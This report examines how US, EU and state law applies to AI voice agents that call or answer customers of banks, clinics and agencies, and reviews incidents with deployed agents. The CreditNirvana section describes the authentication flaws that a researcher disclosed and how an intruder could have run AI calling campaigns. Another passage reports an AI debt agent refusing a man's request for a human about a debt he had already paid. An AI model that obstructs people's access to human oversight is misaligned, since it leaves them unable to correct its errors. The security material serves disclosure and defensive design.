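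Under the FCC's definition, a call in a cloned voice is a robocall even if the caller didn't use an autodialer, equipment that generates and dials numbers automatically. The statute also joins the two conditions with "or". The Congressional Research Service suggests that a call must meet both, but the FCC's reading is the safer guide, and it covers an AI agent that dials a single customer from the bank's records.

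People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 a call, and courts can triple that for wilful violations. The FCC's 2024 ruling carries less weight in those lawsuits than it once did, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that district courts need not follow the agency's interpretation of the TCPA. A defendant could now argue that when Congress restricted artificial voices in 1991, it did not mean ones that generate replies live. That argument looks weak, because synthetic speech is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

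The FCC concluded in 2020 that the TCPA's consent rule does not apply to federal and state governments making official calls, though it does apply to local governments and, in general, contractors. A state benefits office could therefore place a call without consent, but a vendor placing the same call for the office might need it.

Every call that uses an artificial voice must also identify the caller at the beginning and give a contact number. The FCC requires businesses to give the name under which they are registered. A human clerk can ask for a patient and wait until she comes to the phone to name the clinic, but an AI voice has to name it to whoever picks up. A debt collector whose registered name mentions debt recovery would struggle to leave a lawful AI voicemail, because the protected voicemail script allows only a name that does not reveal the collector's business. In October 2025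 the FCC proposed changing the requirement to give a phone number in prerecorded calls, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

The TCPA's requirements do not apply when the customer calls the bank. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) explains that the Act covers only calls that a business makes or initiates, and that its requirements "do not extend to technologies used to answer inbound calls". But if the line drops and the agent calls back, the second call is outbound. The bank will usually have consent for it, but the agent has to identify the bank again, and someone else may have answered.

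### Fraud alerts and health messages

Banks may ring a mobile phone without consent for four purposes, which the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) lists:

- events that suggest fraud or identity theft
- a possible breach of the customer's personal information
- steps to prevent or repair harm from a breach
- what the customer must do to receive a pending money transfer.

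The bank may send at most three messages per event over three days, by call or text, and must honour an opt-out immediately. The calls must be free to the recipient, may not include marketing or debt collection, and should last a minute or less. That length suits a recorded alert, but an agent that verifies the customer, goes through four suspicious transactions and orders a new card will probably take longer, so a bank would be wise to get ordinary consent for longer calls.

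Until November 2026 the exemption covered only numbers the customer had given directly to the bank. Banks and consumer groups argued that this blocked urgent warnings. The FCC now also accepts a number from a "reliable source", which can be a spouse or other family member authorised on the account, another financial institution's records, or the customer's own call to the bank. *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026) lists the same sources for the final rule.

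The wider list of numbers makes it more likely that the wrong person answers. A number copied from another bank may be years out of date. If an impostor passed the identity check on an incoming call, the number captured from that call could later receive the customer's fraud alerts. The exemption removes the need for consent but not the duty of confidentiality, so the agent should still authenticate whoever answers before it mentions a transaction.

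Health providers have a similar exemption for calls to mobile phones, which covers appointment reminders, instructions before an operation, prescription notices and laboratory results. They may use only a number the patient supplied, with at most one message a day and three a week, and may not discuss bills. These calls must also comply with HIPAA. A clinic that calls about a test result without needing TCPA consent can therefore still violate HIPAA if its agent reads the result to the patient's flatmate. Separate, somewhat looser exemptions cover calls to home landlines.

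### The AI notice that the FCC proposed in 2024

The FCC's identification rule requires a business to say who is calling, but not that the voice is a machine. In August 2024 the Commission proposed a rule that would have required callers using an AI-generated voice to disclose it at the beginning of each call, and to mention AI when they first asked for consent. The Commission also asked whether a special tone could serve as the disclosure, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other automated ones. It proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls.

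The FCC has not turned this proposal into a rule. In May 2026, a Congressional Research Service review described an AI notice as something that a pending bill, the QUIET Act, would create. The FCC's next large set of changes, which it circulated in draft on 9 September 2026 and adopted on 30 September, dealt with other matters, including fraud alerts and how people opt out. The law firm Wiley reports in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) that the final order, released on 1 October, took effect on 25 November.

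A 2024 FCC rule would have required a business to stop all automated calls and texts that need consent once a customer opted out of any call or text. The FCC repeatedly postponed the rule because a customer who stopped payment reminders could also have lost fraud alerts and security codes. Under the new order, a business may apply an opt-out from an informational call only to that category. An opt-out from a marketing call still ends all automated marketing from that business.

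Callers may also name one exclusive way to opt out, provided they announce it clearly on the call. The method can be a voice or keypad command during the call, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or phone number. A bank that names none of these must accept any reasonable request, which for a voice agent could include a passing remark such as "please don't ring me about this again". If the bank has named its website, the agent may lawfully direct the customer there instead of acting on the remark, though many customers will find this odd when the software has clearly recognised their request. This option does not extend to exempt calls such as fraud alerts, which keep their own opt-out rules.

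### European and state duties to say that the speaker is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets the broadest notice duty and has applied to conversational systems since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act did not change this date. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, which on the phone means during the greeting.

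The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under their own name. A bank that buys a finished agent can expect the vendor to build the notice in, while a bank that commissions its own may be the provider itself. Article 50 makes an exception where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A menu voice may qualify, but an agent that says "um" like a person almost certainly does not. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

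US states have written narrower laws. California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information. In an audio exchange, the provider must give a spoken disclaimer at the start and the end, and explain how to reach a human. A message needs no disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it, which is impossible in a live conversation. The law does not cover administrative matters such as scheduling and billing.

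That last exemption can reveal which calls contain clinical news. If a clinic's agent says "this message was generated by AI" only on those calls, a flatmate who has heard both kinds can tell them apart from the first sentence. A clinic can avoid this by giving the notice on every call. Patients who hang up once they have their answer also miss the closing disclaimer. AB 3030 requires the notice to stay on display throughout an online chat, but on a phone call, a daughter who takes over halfway through will not have heard the opening notice.

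The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. State and local agencies must tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI before or at the time of the interaction, even if it would be obvious. When AI is used in relation to a health service or treatment, the provider must tell the patient or the patient's representative by the date it first provides the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The provider can do this on a form at the first visit, so its voice agent may not have to identify itself as an AI on later calls. The Act puts no general disclosure duty on private companies, so it does not require a Texas bank's agent to say that it is an AI.

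Utah's law dates from May 2024, and the legislature narrowed it a year later. A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must now disclose this if the consumer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors and nurses, must disclose it at the start of a spoken exchange without being asked, but only in "high-risk" interactions, which include collecting health or financial data and giving personal advice on significant decisions. A business cannot be penalized under these provisions if its agent identifies itself as an AI at the start of the interaction and throughout it.

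An organisation that operates in several of these places will probably find it simplest to have its agent say "I'm an AI assistant" on every live call. The phrase takes about two seconds to say and reveals nothing about the customer.

### Who must agree to a recording

US federal law allows a recording if one party to the call consents, and the business can be that party. About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone's consent. California's statute protects confidential conversations, and a companion section covers calls involving mobile or cordless phones, confidential or not. Callers can sue for $5,000 per violation.

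A business cannot avoid the stricter rule by answering calls from another state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), brokers in Georgia, a one-party consent state, had recorded calls with clients in California. California's Supreme Court applied California law and noted that the firm could have complied by telling clients at the start of each call that it was recording. This is why national call centres play a recording notice to everyone. A caller who hears the notice and stays on the line has generally consented.

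An agent that starts recording when the line connects and gives the notice four seconds later has already recorded part of the call without consent. The banking prototype by Dhagat and colleagues avoids this by playing its notice before it starts recording.

Bystanders are harder to deal with because they don't hear the notice unless the phone is on loudspeaker. If the microphone picks up a couple talking in the background while the caller looks for a document, the business may have recorded a private conversation without their consent. It is doubtful that accidental recording like this breaks California's law, because the statute punishes intentional recording. An agent that stops sending audio to storage while the caller is on hold would avoid the question.

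In the EU and the UK, recording a call counts as processing personal data, so the business has to tell callers about it and have a legal basis, such as consent or a legal duty to record.

### Whether the AI vendor is an eavesdropper

California's wiretap law also punishes anyone who reads or tries to learn the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. The law does not treat a party to a call as an eavesdropper. But if a bank runs its agent through an outside vendor, callers can argue that the vendor is a third party listening without their consent, and that the usual recording notice covered only the bank.

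Both sides cite cases from long before AI. Vendors point to decisions in which one party taped the conversation, and argue that their software is equivalent to the tape recorder. Callers rely on *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), in which a woman had a lawyer listen on an extension while she spoke to her husband. California's Supreme Court found that this could be illegal, because letting an unannounced listener hear a call live is different from telling someone about it afterwards.

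In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called customer service lines, including those of Verizon and Hulu, sued over Google software that can answer callers, transcribe calls and suggest replies to human staff. Neither company is in banking, healthcare or government, but the technology is the same. Google argued that it was only supplying a tool to its business customers and that its terms barred it from training AI on their calls without permission. In February 2025 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. She found that the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, which was enough even if it had promised not to. She also noted that a separate clause of the statute already punishes using intercepted information, so requiring actual use under the clause on reading it would make the separate clause largely redundant.

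Six months later, *Taylor v. ConverseNow* applied similar reasoning to an agent that handles the whole call. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's to order pizza, and ConverseNow's assistant took her name, address and card details. She said she had thought she was dealing only with the restaurant. ConverseNow argued that it was an extension of Domino's. Judge Susan Illston let the wiretap claim proceed because Taylor had alleged that ConverseNow could use callers' data to improve its own products, which would go beyond serving Domino's. Taylor's claim over the recording of a confidential conversation also survived.

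Both decisions came at the start of a case, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither establishes that a vendor broke the law. Other California judges have used a test more favourable to vendors, based on whether the vendor actually used the data for itself. An AI company will find it hard to defend itself under the capability test, since almost any company that holds recordings could train on them. The strongest defence is probably technical, such as a system that deletes audio as soon as it has replied.

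Some later rulings have favored the companies. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (October 2025), a case about tracking software on a health provider's website, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the provider on the wiretap claim. He called the statute's language "a total mess", read it narrowly, and found that Meta, which received the data, had not read it in transit. A voice agent's vendor would have trouble using that argument, because the agent has to interpret speech during the call. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a case about the phone company RingCentral's AI analysis of calls to dental offices. The claim was brought under the federal wiretap law, which exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. A vendor that supplies only the AI and carries no calls may not qualify for that exemption.

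Consent would resolve the issue under either test. A notice such as "Our AI provider records and analyses this call, and may use it to improve its products" informs the caller who else is listening and why. Few businesses will want to say this, but they could instead choose a vendor that keeps no call data.

### Voiceprints

Illinois regulates voiceprints under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, but a recording of someone's voice is not in itself a voiceprint. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which can be electronic. It must publish a deletion schedule and destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional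 or reckless one. Since 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's voiceprint in the same way owes that person damages only once.

A phone agent cannot easily get a written release during a call. It could text a link and wait, but most businesses would do better to enrol customers online beforehand.

The Illinois Act exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, state and local agencies, and information that providers collect for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA. An AI vendor working for an exempt bank may not be exempt itself. Texas has a similar law that exempts voiceprints kept by financial institutions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

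A business can also create voiceprints without trying to authenticate anyone. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer claimed that a drive-through voice assistant had extracted his voiceprint while taking his order. The federal court let the case continue because he had plausibly alleged that the software measured features of his voice that could identify him. Software that separates the speakers on a call often computes a numerical profile of each one. These profiles can help an agent notice when a relative has taken over the phone and avoid disclosing information to the wrong person, but using them may require the consent of both people.

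European law requires a stronger justification for using voiceprints to identify people, usually explicit consent. A caller whose voiceprint is stolen cannot change it as they could a password. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, enrolled callers in a voice recognition system without properly explaining that they could decline. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator ordered HMRC to delete the voiceprints of about five million people who had not given explicit consent.

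### Card security codes and keypad entry

Companies that take card payments agree by contract to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. It forbids them to keep a card's security code, the three or four digits printed on the card, even in encrypted form, once the bank has authorised or declined the payment. They may keep the full card number if they make it unreadable to intruders. Banks that issue cards have a limited exception for security codes, but a hospital or council collecting a payment does not.

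When a caller reads out the code to a voice agent, the code ends up in the recording, the transcript and any logs the vendor keeps. The company must encrypt any copy it stores electronically before authorisation. After authorisation it must remove the code from all of these places, so it needs to know where every copy is.

Call centres have two established ways to keep the card security code out of recordings. The first is to pause the recording while the caller gives the card details. This method was designed for human staff, who hear the code and forget it. With an AI agent, pausing the recording doesn't keep the code out of the transcript or model logs unless engineers pause those as well.

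The second is keypad entry. The caller types the digits, and the phone turns each key press into a pair of tones. Payment software decodes the tones before they reach the agent and the recorder, and replaces them with a flat beep or silence. It sends the digits straight to the payment processor, and the agent receives only notice of whether the payment succeeded. The tones must be masked because simple software can convert recorded tones back into digits.

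Keypad entry suits a voice agent particularly well because the model never receives the code, so callers cannot trick it into repeating the digits. It also keeps people nearby from hearing them. The same method works for a PIN or a birth date during authentication. For callers who cannot use a keypad, a company could use a separate speech recogniser that handles only the digits and stores nothing.

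### Rules that require a recording

The EU's main investment law, MiFID II, requires some financial firms to record phone conversations about clients' orders, even if no transaction follows. Firms must tell clients in advance and keep the recordings for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. The format must prevent anyone from altering or deleting the original. The UK has kept similar rules. In the US, commodity regulators require certain firms to record calls that lead to a trade.

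Other American rules apply only to certain calls. A debt collector may choose whether to record collection calls, but Regulation F requires it to keep any recordings for three years. If a consumer reads out a security code on a recorded call, the collector must keep the recording even though it isn't allowed to keep the code. The federal Telemarketing Sales Rule requires a seller to record the entire call when it already holds the customer's account details and is selling a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. The customer must confirm the account by giving at least its last four digits. If the seller asks for only those four, it has proof of agreement without recording enough digits to charge the card elsewhere.

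### A card payment on a line that must be recorded

Aoife lives in Dublin and rings her investment firm to put €2,000 into a fund, paying by debit card. The firm's voice agent tells her it is an AI and that the firm records its calls. It then checks her identity and takes the order. MiFID II requires the firm to record this conversation and keep the recording for five years.

Suppose the agent next asks her to read out her card number, expiry date and security code. The card standard requires the firm to delete the security code once her bank approves the payment, but the code is in a recording that the firm must not alter. The firm could make a copy without the code for everyday use, but the original would still contain it.

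Pausing the recorder keeps the code out of the recording, but also anything else said during the pause. If Aoife says "actually, make it three thousand" while she looks for her card, the firm has no recording of the instruction it carried out. If the fund then falls, neither side could prove what she asked for.

The recorder can keep running if the customer enters her card details on the keypad. The agent first reads back the order and gets her agreement, then asks her to type the details instead of saying them aloud. The payment software masks the tones and reports that the payment has gone through. The recording contains the order, the change to €3,000 if she makes one, a series of identical beeps, and the agent's confirmation.

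Like many people, Aoife may still say the digits as she types. The agent can interrupt her, but by then she may have said the whole code. The card standard does not override the law, so the firm would have to keep the original recording, restrict who can play it, and document why it holds the code. MiFID II does not require the firm to keep the model's input or the vendor's logs of the call, so the firm should delete the code from both straight away.

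## Incidents and operating records of deployed phone agents

Organisations that run phone agents publish call volumes and waiting times, but rarely how often an agent accepts the wrong caller or says something it should have withheld. Researchers and journalists have found millions of call recordings that outsiders could access over the internet, but there appears to be no well-documented case of a deployed phone agent reading a customer's record to an impostor. The lack of such cases is weak evidence of safety, since hardly anyone is in a position to notice one.

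### The Social Security helpline

SSA's agent is better documented than most because a senator asked for an audit of the helpline in 2025. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025) describes a conversational chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. The answers cover benefits and programmes in general, so it can give them without identifying the caller. Other automated services on the helpline, such as replacement Medicare cards and proof of benefits, involve an individual's record. The auditors checked waiting times and the accuracy of the agency's figures and did not examine how the software identifies callers.

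One of these services can avoid a spoken disclosure simply by mailing the information. Landlords and lenders often ask for a benefit verification letter, which proves what someone receives in benefits. Beneficiaries can ask the agency to mail them one, according to the Social Security Administration's *How can I get a benefit verification letter?* If the letter goes to the address on file, an impostor who requests it learns nothing from the call. The real beneficiary gets an unexpected letter, which is a sign that someone else requested it.

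In August 2025, SSA introduced an optional identity check for calls with its human staff. People with an online account can generate a code there and read it to the employee. The code works only once, so a bystander who overhears it gains little, unlike someone who overhears a birth date, which stays useful for life.

Callers' experiences suggest that the conversational agent mainly gives general answers. A client of the Philadelphia legal-aid group that spoke to AARP called to ask whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment. The agent responded with information about railroad retirement and domestic partnerships. According to KFF Health News, John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments. He got stock answers until the system malfunctioned and transferred him to a person.

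These answers are poor, but an agent limited to stock replies cannot read out a record, whatever the caller says. SSA may not keep its agent that limited. Brian Peltier, who leads the agency's technology, customer data and AI work, said in 2026 that SSA was "on the cusp of really changing the way we operate". GovCIO Media's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* describes growing use of generative and agentic AI both for customer service and inside the agency. To answer the Philadelphia client properly, an agent would have to open the client's file, and SSA would then need a reliable way to verify that the caller was the client.

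The auditors put automated calls at about 300,000 a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. The later figure may be inflated because, until April 2025, the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, so a caller who used several services could be counted several times. The September 2025 figure of 1.6 million automated calls came after the agency corrected its counting method.

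In fiscal year 2025, 23.8 million callers received a callback instead of waiting on hold. The average delay peaked at about two and a half hours in January and was still an hour in September. By the time the phone rings, the caller may be at work, on a bus or away from the phone. Employees handle these calls, not the AI agent, but if an agency automated them, the software would need to check again who had answered.

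SSA's headline measure is speed. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* gives an average of 5.6 minutes to answer a call, down from 28 minutes two years earlier. SSA measures quality less thoroughly, particularly for automated calls. People who speak to an employee can take a survey afterwards, and in 2025 an average of 87 percent of those who responded said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. People who deal only with automation cannot take the survey and have to comment on the agency's website instead. SSA does routinely review transcripts of both kinds of call.

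AARP rang the helpline about 25 times in late 2025 to test the agent. On some calls the agent could not answer basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits, and on others it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for people with low incomes. AARP did not try to get anyone's records, and it acknowledged that the test was unscientific.

SSA OIG planned to begin an audit of the accuracy of the automated services in May 2026, with the stated aim of determining how far they resolved callers' inquiries. The resolution rate will help show whether the agent is useful, but it does not measure whether the agent gave information to the wrong person. For example, a call could count as resolved if the agent told a beneficiary's estranged son why her payment stopped.

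### Payment plans at the tax service

The IRS's first voicebots, introduced in early 2022, answered general questions and did not need to identify callers. In June 2022, the agency announced that eligible callers could also authenticate themselves to a bot and set up a payment plan. To do this, they created a PIN using their most recent IRS bill and some basic personal information. The IRS said it planned to give authenticated callers access to their payment history and current balance later that year.

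The bill makes this check stronger than a birth date and Social Security number alone, because a fraudster who has bought stolen personal data still lacks the bill. It protects much less against people in the same household, since a spouse or flatmate can open the post and probably knows the taxpayer's birthday. Disclosure to them can matter a great deal, for example when one partner is hiding money from the other or preparing to leave.

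The IRS said that by September 2023 its voicebots and text chatbots had together helped more than 13 million taxpayers and set up about $151 million in payment plans. The agency's figures count completed business and leave out how many genuine taxpayers failed the identity check and how many people passed it in someone else's name.

### Company figures from a bank, a health firm and debt collectors

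Commonwealth Bank of Australia put a voice bot on its incoming customer lines in 2025. In July it announced it would cut 45 jobs, and said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. The case is a reason to treat company figures cautiously, because even the effect on staff workload, which is fairly easy to measure, was disputed. The figures also don't cover what the bot could tell customers or how it identified them.

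Hippocratic AI, a Californian company, sells agents that ring patients about matters such as preparing for a procedure or managing a chronic illness. By late 2025 it claimed more than 115 million patient interactions. Its 2024 technical paper describes a main model that talks to the patient while several specialist models check particular subjects. One checks privacy and compliance, including whether the agent has confirmed the patient's identity. This second model may well catch the first one's mistakes, but it is also making a judgement about the conversation, whereas a verification gate would not depend on either model's judgement.

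The company has also published a test in which more than 6,000 clinicians, mostly nurses, made about 307,000 simulated patient calls. The company reports that accuracy rose from about 80 percent in an early version to 99.4 percent in the third release. Accuracy here means whether the agent gives sound medical information, an appropriate measure for risks such as a wrong dose. It does not measure how often the agent discloses information correctly, because the clinicians played patients, not impostors.

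Debt collectors publish the most detailed call figures. Nutun, a South African company, uses an agent called Zoey to collect on its own portfolio of debts. Nutun says Zoey made more than 1.8 million calls in a month and worked on more than 80,000 accounts over the past year (Cline, 2026, *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*). If those accounts shared the month's calls equally, each would have received about 22.

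Nutun also estimated that Zoey would attempt about 90,000 calls in one day and talk for 230 hours, an average of about nine seconds of talk per attempted call. Many attempts must therefore go unanswered or end almost at once, perhaps because they reach voicemail or someone other than the debtor. At this scale, most of the privacy risk may lie in the first sentence or two, because a greeting that hints at a debt would reach many people before the agent had identified any of them.

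Altur, another supplier, places over 2.5 million AI debt calls a month, its co-founder told WIRED. Futurism's retelling of the WIRED story also describes a man named Ben, whom an AI agent pursued for a debt he had already settled. The agent at first refused to connect him to a human, who later confirmed that he owed nothing. The agent had called the right person, but about a debt that its record wrongly showed as unpaid. An outdated record like this may also contain a phone number that has since been reassigned to someone else.

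### CreditNirvana's two broken locks

CreditNirvana, which is owned by the financial technology company Perfios, runs debt collection for lenders in India. In an October 2026 press release, it said its latest products could complete 60 to 70 percent of "collection journeys" without human intervention (CreditNirvana, 2026). Such a system needs borrowers' account histories, past calls and contact details, and the company had already exposed a great deal of such data.

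The security researcher Eaton Zveare found two separate flaws. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) explains them, drawing on Zveare's account and WIRED's report. The first was in the AI call centre. Its web page contained an API key, a secret string that a program sends to prove it may use a service. Browsers download a page's code to run it, so anyone who visited the page received the key. The page had a login screen, but the server relied on the key and did not check the token produced by a successful login. Zveare edited the page code to skip the login and reached the dashboards behind it.

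Those dashboards held about 315,000 recorded calls with customers of one lender, Aditya Birla Capital Finance, along with transcripts and the software's recommended next step for each borrower.

The second flaw was in CreditNirvana's main collections platform. One address on its server returned a list of more than 10,000 platform users without requiring a login. The server also accepted whatever username a request contained, without checking whether the accompanying login token was genuine. Anyone with the list could therefore log in as an administrator by sending that person's username with a made-up token. This gave access to 6.6 million accounts, some of which included identity cards and full credit reports.

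Zveare reported both flaws to CERT-In, India's computer emergency agency, on 30 May 2026. The agency asked for a video demonstration on 1 June and confirmed the next day that it would act. The company fixed both flaws within hours. CERT-In published its notice on 26 October, rating the call centre flaw high in severity and the other critical. Zveare and WIRED published their accounts on 18 November. Bureau of AI's *AI debt collection platform CreditNirvana exposed 6.6 million accounts* (2026) adds that the data belonged to three Indian financial firms and that the flaws may have existed for years. There is no report that anyone else used them. CreditNirvana and Perfios did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment.

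The second flaw matters for the design of voice agents, although neither flaw involved the language model or anything it said on a call. A verification gate depends on the check that this platform skipped. If the database accepts a made-up token, rejecting a caller who fails the identity check does not protect its data, however carefully the model follows its instructions.

According to WIRED, the call centre flaw could also have let an intruder manage the platform's AI agents and run their own calling campaigns. Borrowers would then have received calls from their lender's usual system, made by an agent that had access to real details of their debts but was controlled by the intruder. Even borrowers who checked carefully might have concluded that the calls were genuine.

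Attackers had already broken into a similar control panel in 2024 and taken data from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 10m Conversations Exposed in AI Call Center Hack* reports that they entered the management dashboard of a Middle Eastern AI call centre platform and collected over 10.2 million interactions between consumers, human operators and AI agents. The security firm Resecurity, which disclosed the breach, did not name the platform.

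### Call recordings on open servers

The best-known leak of call recordings happened before language models answered phones. In February 2019 the trade newspaper Computer Sweden found 2.7 million recorded calls to 1177, Sweden's health advice line, on a web server with no password. The recordings went back to 2013 and totalled about 170,000 hours. Callers described their symptoms and their children's illnesses, and some gave their national identity number.

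Human nurses took these calls. MedHelp ran the line for three Swedish regions and passed some calls to Medicall, a subcontractor in Thailand. Another supplier, Voice Integrate, stored the recordings. In 2021 Sweden's data protection regulator fined MedHelp 12 million kronor and Voice Integrate 650,000. It also fined the three regions smaller amounts for not properly telling callers how their data would be used. A clinic that buys a voice agent today may involve at least as many companies, since the phone service, speech recognition, model and recording storage can each come from a different one.

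Sears Home Services, a US appliance repair business, had a comparable leak involving an AI agent. *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (Fowler, 2026) describes three databases without passwords or encryption that held 3.7 million files from 2024 to 2026. About 2.1 million were text files from chats about scheduling, and another 1.4 million were recorded phone calls and their transcripts. The files referred to an assistant called Samantha and contained customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and appointment details. Although this is a retail case, the records closely resemble what a clinic's booking agent would produce.

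Fowler notified the parent company, Transformco, and the databases were closed the next day. The company replied that it had forwarded the notice to the person in charge of the chatbot, but that person never contacted Fowler. Fowler could not establish how long the files had been open, whether anyone else had copied them, or whether Sears or a contractor managed the databases.

Some customers did not hang up properly at the end of a call, and the system kept recording for up to four hours. Fowler heard conversations that had nothing to do with appliances. A text chat log contains only what the customer chose to type and send, whereas a microphone also picks up people who have never contacted the company and do not know they are being recorded. These long recordings are easy to prevent. Software can end a call after a minute or two without a reply meant for it, but an agent that treats any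 sound as a sign that the caller is still there will stay on the line.

Leaked records can also help an impostor on a later call. Fowler points out that they contain details only the company and the customer should know. An impostor who has read that a technician replaced a washing machine pump on 3 March can mention it to the agent and seem to be the owner. If the company uses recent transactions for knowledge-based verification, the leaked file may contain the answers. An impostor could also use the leaked audio to clone the customer's voice.

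Recordings from human call centres have also been exposed. On 4 November 2026 journalists at the South African news agency GroundUp found thousands of recorded calls that anyone could download, many of them about medical schemes, the country's private health insurance. According to *Your Call Is Being Recorded* (Geffen and Cedras, 2026), a software company, Open V, had misconfigured a server that held one customer's calls. The recordings went back to 27 July and had apparently been publicly accessible since 6 September. Open V removed public access after GroundUp warned it, but the journalists think others had probably already downloaded files.

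When a clinic or other organisation leaves a voicemail, the recipient's phone company may store it, and the caller's organisation does not control how securely. In 2020 a researcher found an unprotected database belonging to Broadvoice, a US internet phone company. HealthITSecurity's *350M Voicemails, Health Details Exposed by Misconfigured Database* reports that one part held hundreds of thousands of voicemails, including some about prescriptions and loans. Keeping a message short limits what is disclosed if the recording leaks or a flatmate plays it.

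### Call summaries on other people's phones

LG Uplus, a South Korean phone company, offers an app called ixi-O that transcribes and summarises its customers' calls but does not talk to callers on a company's behalf. In December 2025 the app showed 101 users information about 36 other customers' calls. According to Asia Business Daily's *Contact Information and Call Summaries Exposed*, the information consisted of the other party's phone number, the time of the call and a summary of the conversation. The leak therefore also exposed people who had merely received a call from someone with the app.

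The leak happened because a technician misconfigured a cache during maintenance. A cache is a temporary store that lets a server return recent results without fetching them again. Bizhankook reports that the exposure lasted from 8 p.m. on 2 December until 10:59 the next morning and affected people who had just installed or reinstalled the app. The company says it learned of the problem at about 10 a.m. It reported itself to South Korea's privacy regulator and announced the leak on 6 December. Bizhankook later wrote that the case had not led to an investigation.

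LG Uplus had promoted the app as secure because it processed voice data on the phone. The app did process the audio there, but it sent the text of each call to a server, which summarised it and kept the summary for up to six months so that customers could retrieve it on a new phone. Asia Business Daily's *On-Device AI, Supposedly Secure* found this in the privacy policy. The company later said it was testing a small language model that could write the summaries on the phone, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus*. A two-line summary can be more damaging than the recording because a stranger can find the sensitive part in seconds.

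The same fault in a bank's voice agent would produce a spoken disclosure without any deception. Suppose the agent correctly authenticates Mr Kim and requests his balance from the database, but a faulty cache returns Ms Park's. The agent reads her balance to him, even though the model has followed its instructions. Checking only that the caller is authenticated would not prevent this. The program would also have to check that the account number in the result matches the caller's before passing the balance to the model.

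### Storage leaks and spoken disclosures

The closest documented case of a voice system giving private speech to the wrong person comes from a smart home. In 2018 an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said the device had mistaken a word for "Alexa" and later speech for a request to send a message. It had then asked aloud who should receive the message and mistaken background talk for a name in the contact list. It had read the name back, a step meant to catch errors, but misheard another background remark as "right". The couple said they had not heard any of these questions.

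In Germany, a human call-centre clerk at 1&1 gave a customer's new phone number to his former partner, who had phoned claiming to be his wife and passed the company's weak identity check. The customer learned of the disclosure because she used the number to harass him.

| Incident | Kind | Exposed | How long | Brought to light by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish health line, 2019 | Storage leak; human nurses | 2.7 million calls | Unclear; calls went back to 2013 | Journalists |
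| LG Uplus, 2025 | Storage leak; AI call summaries | 36 customers' calls, shown to 101 users | About 15 hours | The company |
| Sears Home Services, 2026 | Storage leak; AI agent | 3.7 million files, 1.4 million from phone calls | Unknown | A security researcher |
| CreditNirvana, 2026 | Storage leak; AI agents | 6.6 million accounts and about 315,000 calls | Possibly years | A security researcher |
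| Open V, 2026 | Storage leak; human staff | Thousands of calls | About two months | Journalists |
| Amazon Echo, 2018 | Misheard speech; smart speaker | One conversation | One message | The person who received it |
| 1&1, Germany | Spoken disclosure; human clerk | One phone number | One call | The customer who was harassed |

The storage leaks exposed far more records than the spoken disclosures did, but the number of records is a poor guide to harm. No one outside the companies may ever have listened to most of the 2.7 million Swedish recordings. The 1&1 clerk disclosed only a phone number, but to the person the customer least wanted to have it. Pretexters choose their victims, so a spoken disclosure is more likely than a leaked recording to reach someone who will use it.

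### Why a wrong-caller disclosure rarely reaches the record

Outsiders cannot search a bank's past phone calls the way a security researcher can find an open database, which accepts connections from anyone. They would have to call the agent and pose as a customer, which the US ban on pretexting makes risky without the bank's agreement. The organisations themselves are therefore best placed to look for incidents, but they have little reason to publish what they find.

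The impostor will not complain, and the victim usually does not know the call took place. If a fraudster later uses the information elsewhere, the victim cannot tell whether it came from a phone agent, a stolen letter or a data breach. The 1&1 customer was unusual because the number was new and he knew the person who misused it.

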